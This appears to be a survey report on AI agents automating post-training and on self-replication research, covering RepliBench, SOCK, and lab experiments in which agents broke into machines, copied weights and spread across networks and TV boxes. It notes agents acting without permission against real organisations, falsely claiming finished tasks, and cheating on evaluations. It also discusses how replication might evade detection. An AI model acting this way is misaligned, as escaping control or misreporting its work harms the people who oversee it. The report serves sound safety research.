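Athanor gives agents far more time and computing power than PostTrainBench. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight processors, worked as a team for 104 hours. This gave them up to 3,328 processor-hours, more than 300 times the ten allowed in PostTrainBench. The total cost, including the agents' own model fees, was about $12,000.

The goal was also harder. The agents had to turn Qwen3-4B-Base into a single model that was good at six things, and they could not call or download a stronger model as a teacher. A program that they could not change scored their models on a development suite of six tasks. Zhou and colleagues also kept a second suite that the agents did not know about, which tested the same skills with different questions.

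| Model | Development suite | Hidden suite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, before training | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Official Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 66.5 | 47.9 |

The agents' model and the official one are level, with differences of under one point. Under the settings the agents used during the campaign, the official model was ahead by 66.4 to 66.1. This still answers the main objection to the BFCL results, because one model matched the official release across several skills, on questions that the agents could not have trained towards.

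The agents reached this result by combining known methods. They fine-tuned the base model on public examples of step-by-step reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, with one agent's change to how the model generates its attempts. They also averaged the weights of models that different agents had trained, and trained models on the team's earlier output. The agents passed results and models to one another within hours. After hour 21, every new best model combined work by more than one agent.

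The agents' weaknesses resembled those in PostTrainBench. All four settled on the same public dataset within the first hour, and dropped the alternatives they tried later because these scored lower. Zhou and colleagues consider this lack of variety the clearest limit, and attribute it to using four copies of one model with the same starting knowledge. The agents also rarely checked whether the answers in training examples were right, though they were good at noticing examples that were too long or badly formatted.

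Before the agents started, Zhou and colleagues supplied working starter code for each of the main training methods, removed test questions from the public datasets, and built software that ran the jobs and recovered from failures. Between campaigns they read the agents' records and fixed whatever had slowed the agents down. An agent in PostTrainBench has to do all of this alone, and Opus 4.5 lost hours in the Gemma run as a result. Athanor changed the agent, budget, tools and team size all at once, so its result cannot show which change mattered most.

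The agents also had some indirect help from teacher models, because the people who published much of the public data had generated it with stronger models. Qwen's developer likewise built the official model by distilling larger ones. Matching the official model on six skills leaves out others that its developer had to consider, such as safety.

### Teaching a model to train models

The agents in these tests learned to do post-training only indirectly, from general training on text and code. Gao and colleagues trained a model specifically to do post-training. Their system, RSI-Dojo, contains 281 practice tasks, in each of which the agent tries to improve a small model's performance on a benchmark.

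1. **Finding tasks.** An automatic process searched three years of papers from major AI conferences, along with an existing collection of tests, and found 547 candidates. Agents rebuilt the scoring software, which worked for 315.
2. **Filtering tasks.** The process kept tasks with reliable scores on which GPT-5-mini beat Qwen3-4B-Base by at least 10 points, since a task on which a better model does no better cannot reward good training. This left 281.
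3. **Collecting examples.** Stronger models attempted the tasks, with up to five hours for each run and the extra written advice.
4. **Filtering examples.** The researchers discarded runs that involved cheating, contained known mistakes or failed to improve the small model. They kept 324 sessions and split them into 1,240 training examples.
5. **Training.** They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights, on those examples. Its later tests did not include the extra advice.

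The model's score on PostTrainBench 1.1 rose from 13.08 to 29.95. It closed 51% of the gap between base and official models, up from 13%. GPT-5.5 scored 27.80 and GLM-5.2 scored 29.52 under the same conditions, so a fairly small open-weight model had caught up with much larger ones at this task. A smaller model, with 9 billion weights, improved from 7.72 to 16.46. Gao and colleagues tested every model on a weaker processor than the official benchmark uses, with useful datasets downloaded in advance.

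Much of the gain came from completing a training run more often. Before it was trained, the larger model completed a run in 15 of the 28 combinations and ended with an improved model in 11. Afterwards, it completed a run in all 28 and ended with an improved model in 26. Its judgement also improved, but less, with the share of its training attempts that raised the score going from 25% to 35%, compared with 49% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

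Both filters on the examples were important. Gao and colleagues tested this on a shorter version of the benchmark that OpenAI introduced. It covers 12 combinations and scores each by the share of the gap closed, limited to between 0 and 100%. The model reached 53% when its examples had passed both filters, 31% with only the check for mistakes, and 26% with only the check for improvement. Checking only for improvement is not enough because a run can succeed despite bad decisions, and a model trained on that run learns those decisions too.

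The model was also weak in areas that its examples covered poorly. On the shorter test, it closed 95% of the gap in function calling but none of the gap in competition mathematics. The stronger models had rarely made progress on difficult mathematics, so almost no runs on it passed the filters. The model was also weak at creative writing, because the examples contained no distillation from a teacher.

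Zheng and colleagues took the filtering further with RSI-Prime, a set of 350 complete runs. They kept a run only if it had closed more than half the gap to the official model. They divided the runs into individual decisions, such as a choice of dataset, and had GLM-5.3 vote three times on the quality of each. During fine-tuning, the bad decisions stayed in the model's context, but the model was not trained to imitate them.

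Fine-tuning GLM-5.3 on the complete runs raised its score from 36.56 to 45.61, and leaving out the bad decisions raised it to 48.24. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the runs rather than from removing the bad decisions. The test covered only one base model, Qwen3-4B, and six skills, one of which, HumanEval, overlapped with the fine-tuning data. These scores cannot be compared with leaderboard scores that average four base models. In version 1.1, the official Qwen3-4B scored 63.75, while official models averaged 51.14.

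RSI-Dojo and RSI-Prime come closer to recursive self-improvement than ordinary PostTrainBench runs do, because they improve the model that does the training. But people started that improvement, and in RSI-Dojo the examples came from other, stronger models. Gao and colleagues state that they did not have their trained model build a better successor to itself. That would require the 35-billion-weight model to post-train a model of its own size into one that is better at post-training than it is. Every base model in PostTrainBench has at most 4 billion weights, and the benchmark does not test whether the models that agents post-train can train other models.

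## Tests of the separate skills that replication needs

Evaluators can let an agent run a whole post-training project, because failure usually just produces a bad model, but they cannot safely let one attempt a whole replication. A realistic test would send an agent onto the open internet to find money, computers and weights, and success would leave a copy running where nobody could easily stop it. Even narrower tests can go wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents in 10 of 122 runs of a security exercise had acted without permission against real people and organisations (*Incident Report*, 2026).

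Evaluators therefore divide replication into skills and test each one in a closed environment. This also shows progress earlier. An agent that improves from completing two of five steps to completing four still scores zero on a test of the whole task, and the zero doesn't show where it failed. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), which covers long security tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash at first seemed bad at reusing its earlier results because, in most failures, it had not reached the stage that would have produced them.

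### RepliBench

AISI's *RepliBench*, from April 2025, is a large set of such tests. To design it, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace an accident back to the faults that could combine to cause it. They started from a replicating agent and worked backwards to four abilities:

- obtaining the model's weights from a controlled environment,
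- obtaining the money or computing power to run new copies,
- setting up a working copy on a new machine, and
- keeping access to that machine for long periods without coming back under human control.

AISI divided these skills further into 20 families, with 86 tasks in total. In one family, the agent has to open an account with a cloud provider. In another, it has to move a model's weights to a different server past security measures of varying strength. In a third, it has to set up copies of itself across a network, and the copies have to be able to do the same. AISI ran the tasks in isolation and simulated outside services, such as payment companies, where it could.

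In 15 of the 20 task families, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest variants, this was true in 9 families. Allowing ten attempts is generous, because an agent that succeeds at a task only about 7% of the time has an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.933¹⁰ = 0.50).

Models did well on tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a server of the right size or making a cryptocurrency payment. They had more trouble getting model weights past realistic defences and setting up agents that would keep running reliably. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but they failed completely at "know your customer" checks, which financial companies use to confirm a customer's identity. The task required fake identity images, and the models made only crude ones. AISI expected scores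 to improve substantially because better image generators had come out since the test.

Some failures had little to do with skill. Models claimed to have finished tasks without doing anything, refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious. Their scores may therefore understate their abilities.

AISI presents RepliBench mainly as a way to argue that a model cannot replicate. A model that fails at necessary skills probably cannot replicate, but passing every task would not prove that it can. The argument depends on whether the listed skills are really necessary. For example, an agent that breaks into computers or has a human accomplice may not need to pass an identity check.

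### Scores since April 2025

Those results come from models now several generations old. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The report also gives the best score in each area for the third quarter of 2025.

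| Area | Best model's score |
|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | 80% |
| Obtaining computing power | 84% |
| Setting up copies on new machines | 46% |
| Keeping access to those machines | 70% |

Setting up copies was clearly the weakest area. The four scores may come from different models, so perhaps no single model reached all of them. AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified, and that a real agent would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. It thought models at the time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

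The list of posts on AISI's blog in late November 2026 included no newer RepliBench scores. Other tests from 2026 suggest that current models would score considerably higher. In spring 2026, AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the second model able to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from beginning to end. AISI also found that agents score higher when allowed more computing power, so the limits in older tests may have lowered scores. But cheating can inflate scores, and AISI found some in all of its cyber capability tests.

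Company system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, show a similar change in hacking, which is one way to obtain computers or weights. In mid-2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 models could find security flaws and build pieces of an attack, but could not carry out a whole attack on well-defended targets without help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI may not have run the same tests on both models, but the cards suggest that agents can progress within months from building pieces of an attack to doing most of the work of a whole one.

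Tests of separate skills also stop being useful once models pass nearly all of them. By February 2026, Claude models had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of its junior researchers, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

### SOCK

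*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades replication by level instead of by skill, on two scales from 0 to 5. The copying scale starts with duplicating a file in the same folder. Level 2 is copying to a neighbouring container (an isolated environment in the same test network), and the top levels involve spreading across networks and managing many copies. The persistence scale starts with a program that ends when its parent does. At level 2 the program restarts on a schedule, and at level 5 it survives in the computer's hardware or in the layer of software that runs virtual machines.

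SOCK has only five tasks, and none goes above level 2 on either scale. Eight models attempted all five and passed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations. These results are modest because the agents copied their own code, not a model's weights. Two tasks accept a harmless program in place of a copy of the agent. Agents did not have to obtain money or computers, and no copy had to make another copy.

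The overall score is hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five, yet both scored 52.76. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five and came last, with 7.58. The formula rewards speed, stealth and low use of resources as well as success, and it combines the tasks in a way that lets one or two very low results pull down the total. Raizada and colleagues describe the score as a measure of efficiency. Since a model can replicate even if it does so slowly, the number of tasks passed is a better guide to what it can do.

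### Why the parts do not add up to the whole

Suppose replication takes five steps and an agent succeeds at each in 80% of tests. If it gets one attempt at each step and the results are independent, it completes all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Average scores across the steps of replication can be misleading. An agent that always succeeds at four steps and always fails at the fifth averages 80% but can never replicate. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines success rates on tasks such as retrieving weights, copying files between machines and starting a model into one estimate of replication ability. Such an estimate needs to be very low when the agent fails at any essential step.

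Multiplying the scores does this, but the product is right only if failures are independent and the agent cannot try again. The table shows three agents that score 80% on every step and differ only in why they fail.

| Pattern of failures | One attempt per step | Up to three attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| By chance, independently at each step | 33% | 96% |
| At every step, in the same fifth of environments | 80% | 80% |
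| At exactly one step in every environment, a different step in each fifth | 0% | 0% |

Allowing three attempts at each step raises the first agent's success rate per step from 80% to 99.2%, which gives it a 96% chance of completing all five steps (0.992⁵ ≈ 0.96). Extra attempts don't help the other two agents, because they don't change what causes those agents to fail. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) models this difference by giving each task its own probability of success for a particular agent, which stays the same across attempts even when the outcome varies. An average of 80% could come from tasks that the agent completes 80% of the time each, or from a mix of tasks it always completes and tasks it always fails. To tell these apart, evaluators need to publish results for each task over several attempts, not only the average.

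Correlated failures also mean that the product of the stage scores is not always an upper limit on the true overall rate. *FORTIS* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their permissions, multiplies the scores from two stages and calls the result an optimistic upper bound, because mistakes in the first stage can carry over into the second. But if the same requests are easy at both stages, two scores of 80% give a product of 64% while the true rate could be as high as 80%.

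The same problem affects AISI's four best scores from 2025. Their product is 22%, or 27% for an open-weight model, which does not need to obtain its weights. Neither figure is a probability of replication, because each score averages tasks of varying difficulty, and a real attempt would require only some of those tasks, but in harder versions.

How much retrying helps also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) compares tasks in which every failure sends the agent back to the beginning with tasks in which it keeps its progress. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent can make 40 attempts in total, each with a 10% chance of completing the current step. The agent finishes about 0.3% of the time if every failure sends it back to the first step, and 58% of the time if it keeps its progress.

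Replication probably includes some steps that an agent can retry and others where one failure could end the whole effort. An agent can usually repeat a failed software installation, but a failed attempt to steal weights may alert the company. Tests in which failure has no consequences will overstate the chance of success at steps like stealing weights. With open-weight models, however, many people can run many agents. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of completing every step, 500 attempts would have a 99% chance of producing at least one success.

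These small probabilities are hard to rule out. An agent that succeeds at a step 10% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about a third of the time, and an evaluator could easily conclude that it lacks the skill. Ten failures are good evidence against a high success rate, but only weak evidence that the rate is zero rather than 10%.

Success rates can also change during replication. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which small models left notes for later copies of themselves. Success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A test that starts every agent without such notes would miss this improvement.

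A test of one skill starts with the earlier steps already completed, but in a full run the agent has to work with the results of its own earlier mistakes and keep track of more information. Air and colleagues gave the copying stage to a subagent partly so that its context, the text a model can read at once, would start empty instead of full of details from the break-in.

In the Anthropic experiment, models with 30 billion weights or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them (Zhou and Freeman 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). One 9-billion-weight model got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In the same simplified tests, the larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 could complete the whole sequence.

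## Laboratory experiments on complete replication

Four research groups have let agents attempt the whole sequence, from the first command to a working copy. All four reported successes, but their tests were quite different. Researchers at Fudan University had agents copy themselves on a machine that the agents already controlled. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research also had agents break into a second machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, let an agent spread through a simulated company network for a week. Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic studied whether an agent could spread across cheap household devices.

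People started every experiment and told the agents to replicate, so the results show whether agents can replicate, not whether they would do so without being told. The experiments differ in whether the agent copied itself or another model, and in which obstacles the researchers removed.

| Experiment | Acting model | What it copied | What the researchers made easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | Open-weight models | Itself | The agent already controlled the machine |
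| Air and colleagues, open-weight runs | Qwen | Itself | One planted flaw per machine and no defences |
| Air and colleagues, closed-model runs | Claude or GPT | Qwen | The same |
| Guan and colleagues | An open-weight model | Itself on machines with a suitable processor, only its scaffold on others | Planted flaws on every machine |
| Zhou and Freeman | GLM-5.2 | Llama3.1-8B | A connection without a password on every device |

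### Copying on the same machine

Fudan's first paper, from December 2024, tested two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. A run succeeded if it ended with a separate, running copy of the model. Llama succeeded in 50% of its runs and Qwen in 90%. In March 2025 the group reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves, including some with only 14 billion weights. Air and colleagues cite a 70% success rate for one of the more reliable systems, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights.

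To pass this test, an agent has to find its own weights, start a second copy of the software that runs them, and check that the copy responds. It does not have to get past a password, find a suitable computer or move a large file over a network.

The Fudan researchers argued that this crossed a "red line", meaning a capability that AI systems should never have. The experiments did cross it if that capability is making a working copy of oneself without help, but not if it is making copies that people cannot stop. The copies ran on the researchers' own machine and would have stopped when someone switched it off.

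An online critique, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, answers "yes and no" to whether the result is concerning, and points to statistical gaps. With ten trials per model, Llama's true success rate could plausibly lie between 24% and 76%, and Qwen's between 60% and 98%. The trials therefore show that both models could do the task, but not that Qwen was better at it.

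The critique also notes that both models were weaker than the leading ones of the time. This makes the result more worrying in one way, because the skill was already widely available. But a threshold that ordinary models had passed by 2024 does little to help decide which new models need extra precautions. The experiments are more useful as evidence that installing a copy is a separate skill, and a fairly easy one once an agent has full access to a suitable machine.

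### Breaking in and installing a copy

Air and colleagues required the agent to gain access to the target machine. The agent received one set of instructions at the start, which named the target, and then worked without help. Each target ran a web application with a single, easily exploited flaw. The machine also had enough disk space and the right graphics processors for the model, so the agent did not have to search for suitable hardware. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

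The success rates in the table leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Acting model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

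Excluding refusals, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B each succeeded in a third of their runs, but there were so few runs that the true rate for either could be from about 20% to 50%. If refusals count as failures, the success rate falls to 15% for GPT-5.4 and 27% for Qwen3.6-27B.

Leaving out refusals makes more sense for open-weight models, because users can fine-tune them to stop refusing. Users cannot retrain closed models as freely, so refusals there are a real obstacle, though an unreliable one. Air and colleagues found that refusal rates depended partly on how the request described the task.

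The same test on three releases of Claude shows where the improvement came from. Again, the figures leave out refusals.

| Stage the agent reached | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled the target | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Copied the weights | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Started the software that runs the model | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Got a response from the copy | 6% | 16% | 81% |

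The targets were so easy to break into that Opus 4 already succeeded every time, so the experiment could not detect any improvement in hacking. The later models did improve at moving the weights and getting them to run, which agrees with AISI's finding that setting up copies was the weakest of the four areas it tested. OpenAI's models also improved quickly. GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in 85 runs, and four months later GPT-5.4 produced 12 in 36.

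Many runs with the open-weight models failed when the first agent handed over to a subagent. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained control of the target in 30 runs but started a subagent in only 15 of them. Qwen3.6-27B started a subagent in 27 of the 28 runs in which it gained control. All 27 subagents copied the weights, but only 16 got the copy running. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to transfers that took too long or to agents running out of context. They did not adapt their general-purpose scaffolds to the task, so better scaffolds might raise the success rates without any change to the models.

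The agents chose how to transfer the weights. In most successful runs they copied the files directly from the first machine, but some downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, although nobody had suggested it. Blocking the connection between two infected machines may therefore not prevent an open-weight model from replicating if the second machine can still reach the internet.

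### Copies that make more copies

Air and colleagues tested whether a working copy could make another. They saved the state of a machine after a successful run, restarted it, and gave the copy a new target with a different flaw. They then repeated the process with a copy of the copy. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs from the original machine, 9% from the first copy and 6% from the second.

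The copies had the same weights as the original, so the decline probably doesn't mean the model got worse. Each round had a different target, and the copies worked on machines that an agent, rather than a person, had set up. They still gained control of the next machine in at least 94% of runs, and most failures happened while they were transferring or starting the model. At these success rates, an agent with one attempt per round would make three copies in a row about once in a thousand tries (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001).

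Retries and better models improve those odds. In another experiment, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada and did not intervene again. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers had rented all four machines, given each target a different flaw, and arranged for each copy to find the next target under the same name. They stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

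One completed chain shows that this can happen, but not how often. In a related test on the researchers' own servers, each subagent had to start the next agent itself rather than rely on the researchers' software to do it. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 1 of 16.

### A week in a simulated company network

In those chains, the researchers chose one target for each copy. Guan and colleagues gave their agent a network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They set up each machine with weaknesses that are common in company networks. The agent started on one machine with no advance knowledge of the others, and had to find them and work out how to get in. Guan and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each.

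On average, the agent identified 31.3 weaknesses in the network of 33 machines, gained high-level control of 23.1 machines and placed copies on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The paper reports that the agent controlled 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to come from dividing by the 31.3 weaknesses.

The copies made further copies. The longest line of descent averaged 5.1 generations and reached 7 in at least one run. Over a week, that average is about one generation every 1.4 days, or faster if the spread slowed before the week ended. This is much slower than the 54 minutes per copy in Air and colleagues' chain, where each agent already knew its target and the machine was ready to run the model.

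Only some of the copies could work alone. The agent installed the model on machines with a suitable graphics processor. On other machines it installed only the scaffold, which sent queries to a machine running the model. A copy without the model would therefore stop making decisions if it lost contact with every machine that had it. Only the copies with their own weights count as complete replicas, so the average of 20.4 overstates their number. The group was still hard to stop at a single point because several machines could run the model.

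The model was small enough to run on one graphics processor. Guan and colleagues think small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they knew too few technical details, rather than because they reasoned poorly. Their scaffold compensated by dividing the work into phases, questioning the model from several angles before each decision, recording what the agent found, and supplying specialist guidance when it was relevant. This fits the evidence from scaffold editing, in which tools helped most by supplying information that a model's weights lacked.

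The scaffold also let the agent read published notices about new security flaws. In the experiments, it used these notices to exploit three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training data ended. An ordinary computer worm, such as WannaCry in 2017, carries a fixed set of attacks, so it can no longer spread once people fix the flaws it relies on. An agent that reads about new flaws can keep finding ways in, at least on machines whose owners are slow to install fixes.

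People wrote this scaffold specifically for breaking into networks, whereas Air and colleagues used general coding tools. The Toronto results are therefore better evidence of what a skilled attacker could build than of what an ordinary agent could do if it tried to escape. Outsiders will also find them harder to check, because Guan and colleagues withheld parts of their method to avoid helping criminals and plan to give access only to researchers who pass a review. Air and colleagues published their code and records.

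### Spreading to household devices

A replicating agent that needs data-centre processors can copy itself to few machines. Zhou and Freeman therefore tested devices such as Android television boxes, which plug into a television to stream video. These boxes are cheap and very common, some makers rarely issue security updates, and owners are unlikely to notice an extra program.

The complete replication test used eight emulated Android devices (programs that imitate real ones) running in Google's cloud. *Claude团队又搞事*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes the procedure. The researchers placed the first agent on one device. GLM-5.2 then had to find another device, connect to it, transfer a model and the scaffold, get the model running, and start the next generation. It reached all eight devices in four of five runs and seven in the other.

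Zhou and Freeman left a connection for software developers open on every device, without a password. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they therefore treat the result as an upper bound. A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), also mentions that the tests left out some security steps. So, unlike Air and colleagues, Zhou and Freeman mainly tested what happens after an agent has a way in.

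GLM-5.2 installed a much weaker model, Llama3.1-8B, on each device. The experiment therefore does not show that the installed model could have continued the spread on its own.

Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware is difficult because each type of device needs its own software, and small mismatches can stop the model from starting. In their work with small models, Zhou and Freeman studied this step most closely. They had Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, install Llama3.1-8B on nine types of machine, ranging from a small Nvidia circuit board to a computer with a powerful gaming processor. Qwen3.5-9B failed on only one type.

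This work also produced the notes that helped later generations succeed more often. When one agent got stuck, a new one with the same weights took over and received its predecessor's notes, error messages and record of failed attempts. According to 华尔街见闻, letting the small model query Claude Opus 4.8 for advice did not help, apparently because the small model could not come up with the right questions when it was stuck.

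Notes would help a spreading agent, since they are tiny compared with the weights and can be copied along with them. But in this test, a new agent could take over after a failure. Outside the lab, an agent that crashed the device or alerted its owner might have no successor there to read the notes.

### Running a larger model on television boxes

In a separate demonstration, Zhou and Freeman showed that television boxes can together run a much larger model. They bought 15 boxes for about $55 each, or $825 in total. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, which has 26 billion weights, so the researchers put two of its layers on each box. To produce a token, the boxes run their layers in turn, each passing its intermediate results to the next.

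People set up this demonstration, so it is evidence about the hardware, not about any agent's ability to replicate. The group produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 17 words a minute. At that rate, a task requiring 100,000 tokens of output would take about three days.

The researchers then considered what many such boxes could do. The security news site CyberScoop reports that Kimwolf, a botnet (a collection of hijacked machines controlled by one person or group), took over more than 2 million unofficial Android television devices. The following calculation gives the combined computing power of 2 million boxes at the speed measured in the demonstration.

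1. Groups of 15 would give 2,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 133,000 copies of the model.
2. At 0.39 tokens per second each, they would produce 133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens per second in total.
3. 华尔街见闻 equates 80,000 tokens per second with 40 H100 data-centre processors, or 2,000 tokens per second for each processor. At that rate, 52,000 tokens per second would equal 26 processors.

华尔街见闻 gives a total of 80,000 tokens per second for the 2 million boxes, but each group would have to produce 0.6 tokens per second, about 50% more than the demonstration achieved. The difference may be because a group can work on several pieces of text at once. With only one piece, each box spends most of its time waiting for the other 14.

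Boxes in different homes would probably generate tokens more slowly than the 15 in the laboratory, which shared a local network. The laboratory group took about 2.6 seconds per token. If each of the 15 transfers took an extra tenth of a second over the internet, each token would take about 4.1 seconds, and the total for 2 million boxes would fall to about 33,000 tokens per second.

People also switch their boxes off. If each box were available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 in a group would be available at once only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). Storing each part of the model on several boxes would solve this, but the same number of boxes would then support fewer copies of the model.

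On any of these assumptions, 2 million hijacked boxes would have as much computing power as a few dozen data-centre processors, a tiny fraction of what AI companies use. Computing power is therefore not the main reason to worry about such a network. Zhou and Freeman emphasise that no one could shut it off from a central point. They also expect the number of copies to take days to double, which would give defenders more time than Air and colleagues' chain of servers did.

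### Planted weaknesses

The most common criticism of these experiments is that the researchers made the break-ins too easy. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly told *The Guardian* that the Palisade experiment's test environments were "like soft jelly" compared with real ones (quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*). He expected monitoring on a real network to change the outcome.

Air and colleagues concede much of this in their paper. Their targets had no web application firewalls, no limits on repeated requests and no software to detect intruders. The applications also stored login details for the whole machine in places an agent could reach, which real applications rarely do. On a real system, an attacker would usually need several more steps to gain the same control.

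They reply that their main contribution is showing what happens after a break-in, and that other work already shows AI improving at hacking. The data partly support this. Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 both broke into nearly every target, so the large difference in their final scores must come from how well they installed the copy. Harder targets would lower the overall success rate but would not remove the improvement in installing copies. But the 81% for Opus 4.6 applies only to targets with a flaw that is easy to exploit, so it should not serve as an estimate for real machines.

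The criticism applies differently to Guan and colleagues, who chose weaknesses that occur in real company networks and left their agent to discover which machine had which. But every machine had at least one weakness, while in a well-run network many would have none that the agent could use. Copies would then spread to fewer machines and might never reach parts of the network behind the secure machines. The 62% share of machines the agent reached therefore depends on how vulnerable the researchers made the network.

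Planted weaknesses may be least misleading for the television boxes, because criminals have already taken over millions of them. Kimwolf's operators did this with conventional software, not a language model. That shows how many weak devices exist, but also that defenders and rival criminals would be competing for them.

Finding targets may be harder than breaking into them. Air and colleagues consider finding targets the step most likely to limit replication in the wild. Few servers on the internet have a suitable graphics processor, and an agent would need to find one that it could both reach and exploit. Their experiments did not test this step, because they told the agent where its target was. Guan and colleagues' agent did search for targets, but only among 33 machines.

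### Network traffic and real defences

Model weights are very large files, which makes them slow to copy. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 gigabytes, so copying them takes about 16 minutes at 1 gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. A defender could look for such transfers, for new programs that run models, or for processors that are suddenly busy.

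Air and colleagues agree that all of these are detectable, but give several reasons why defenders might miss them. The agents transferred files in different ways and set up each copy differently, so a fixed description of one copy might not match the next. Companies with powerful graphics processors often move large models for legitimate reasons. Each copy also took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intruder.

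The comparison with 10 days is weaker than it looks because that median covers all kinds of intrusion, including those by people who work hard to stay hidden. An agent that moves 119 gigabytes at a time may be much easier to notice, and automatic systems can cut off a machine within minutes if they recognise the activity. But an agent might learn to transfer the weights more slowly, or download them from a site that the company already uses. The targets had no detection software, so the experiment provides no data on how quickly an agent would be detected.

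Size is less of a problem for small models, but it still matters. According to 华尔街见闻, the defences Zhou and Freeman discuss include detecting unusual traffic, since a compressed model with a few billion weights still takes up several gigabytes. A television box that downloads that much looks as if it is streaming a film, but one that repeatedly sends that much to other homes is more suspicious, and the internet provider could see it. Zhou and Freeman also suggest making devices harder to break into, for instance by banning weak default passwords, as Britain has done. Such measures need to protect only enough devices to keep the reproduction number *R* below 1.

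Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their agent no instructions or tools for covering its tracks, which makes it easier to detect than a criminal's agent might be. The experiment also could not show how long copies would last once a security team began to remove them. The researchers propose defences including detecting the agent, dividing networks into isolated parts, and using a version of the same agent to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them.

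A more informative experiment would keep the 33 machines and add a security team with ordinary monitoring tools. The researchers could then measure how long each copy survived as well as how fast the agent made new ones. Repeating the experiment with an agent that tries to hide would show how much of the defenders' success depended on the first agent being easy to detect.

Some criticism concerns how companies present the results. The Japanese site クラウド Watch's *Anthropicが「AIワーム」を予告 「恐怖をあおる」との批判も* (2026) reports complaints that Anthropic's warning stokes fear. A shortened version of Ars Technica's report, *Anthropic warns small AI models could self-replicate through IoT devices* (2026), calls the finding "necessarily tempered" because the experiment met significant obstacles, but still considers the results a reason for concern about new kinds of worm. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman as writing,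 "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

### The forecast for small models

On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman predicted that models with 30 billion weights or fewer would match GLM-5.2's result by the end of the year if they kept improving at their historical rate. They added that small agents that carry their own weights from device to device might be possible soon afterwards.

Some small models could already replicate, but under different conditions from those in the forecast. Qwen3.6-27B, which is below the forecast's limit of 30 billion weights, copied itself through a chain of three servers in May. Those servers were similar to each other and well suited to running models, whereas the forecast concerns unfamiliar devices. Guan and colleagues' agent also ran on a single graphics processor, but one large processor can hold a model with more than 30 billion weights, so their model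 may have been above the forecast's limit.

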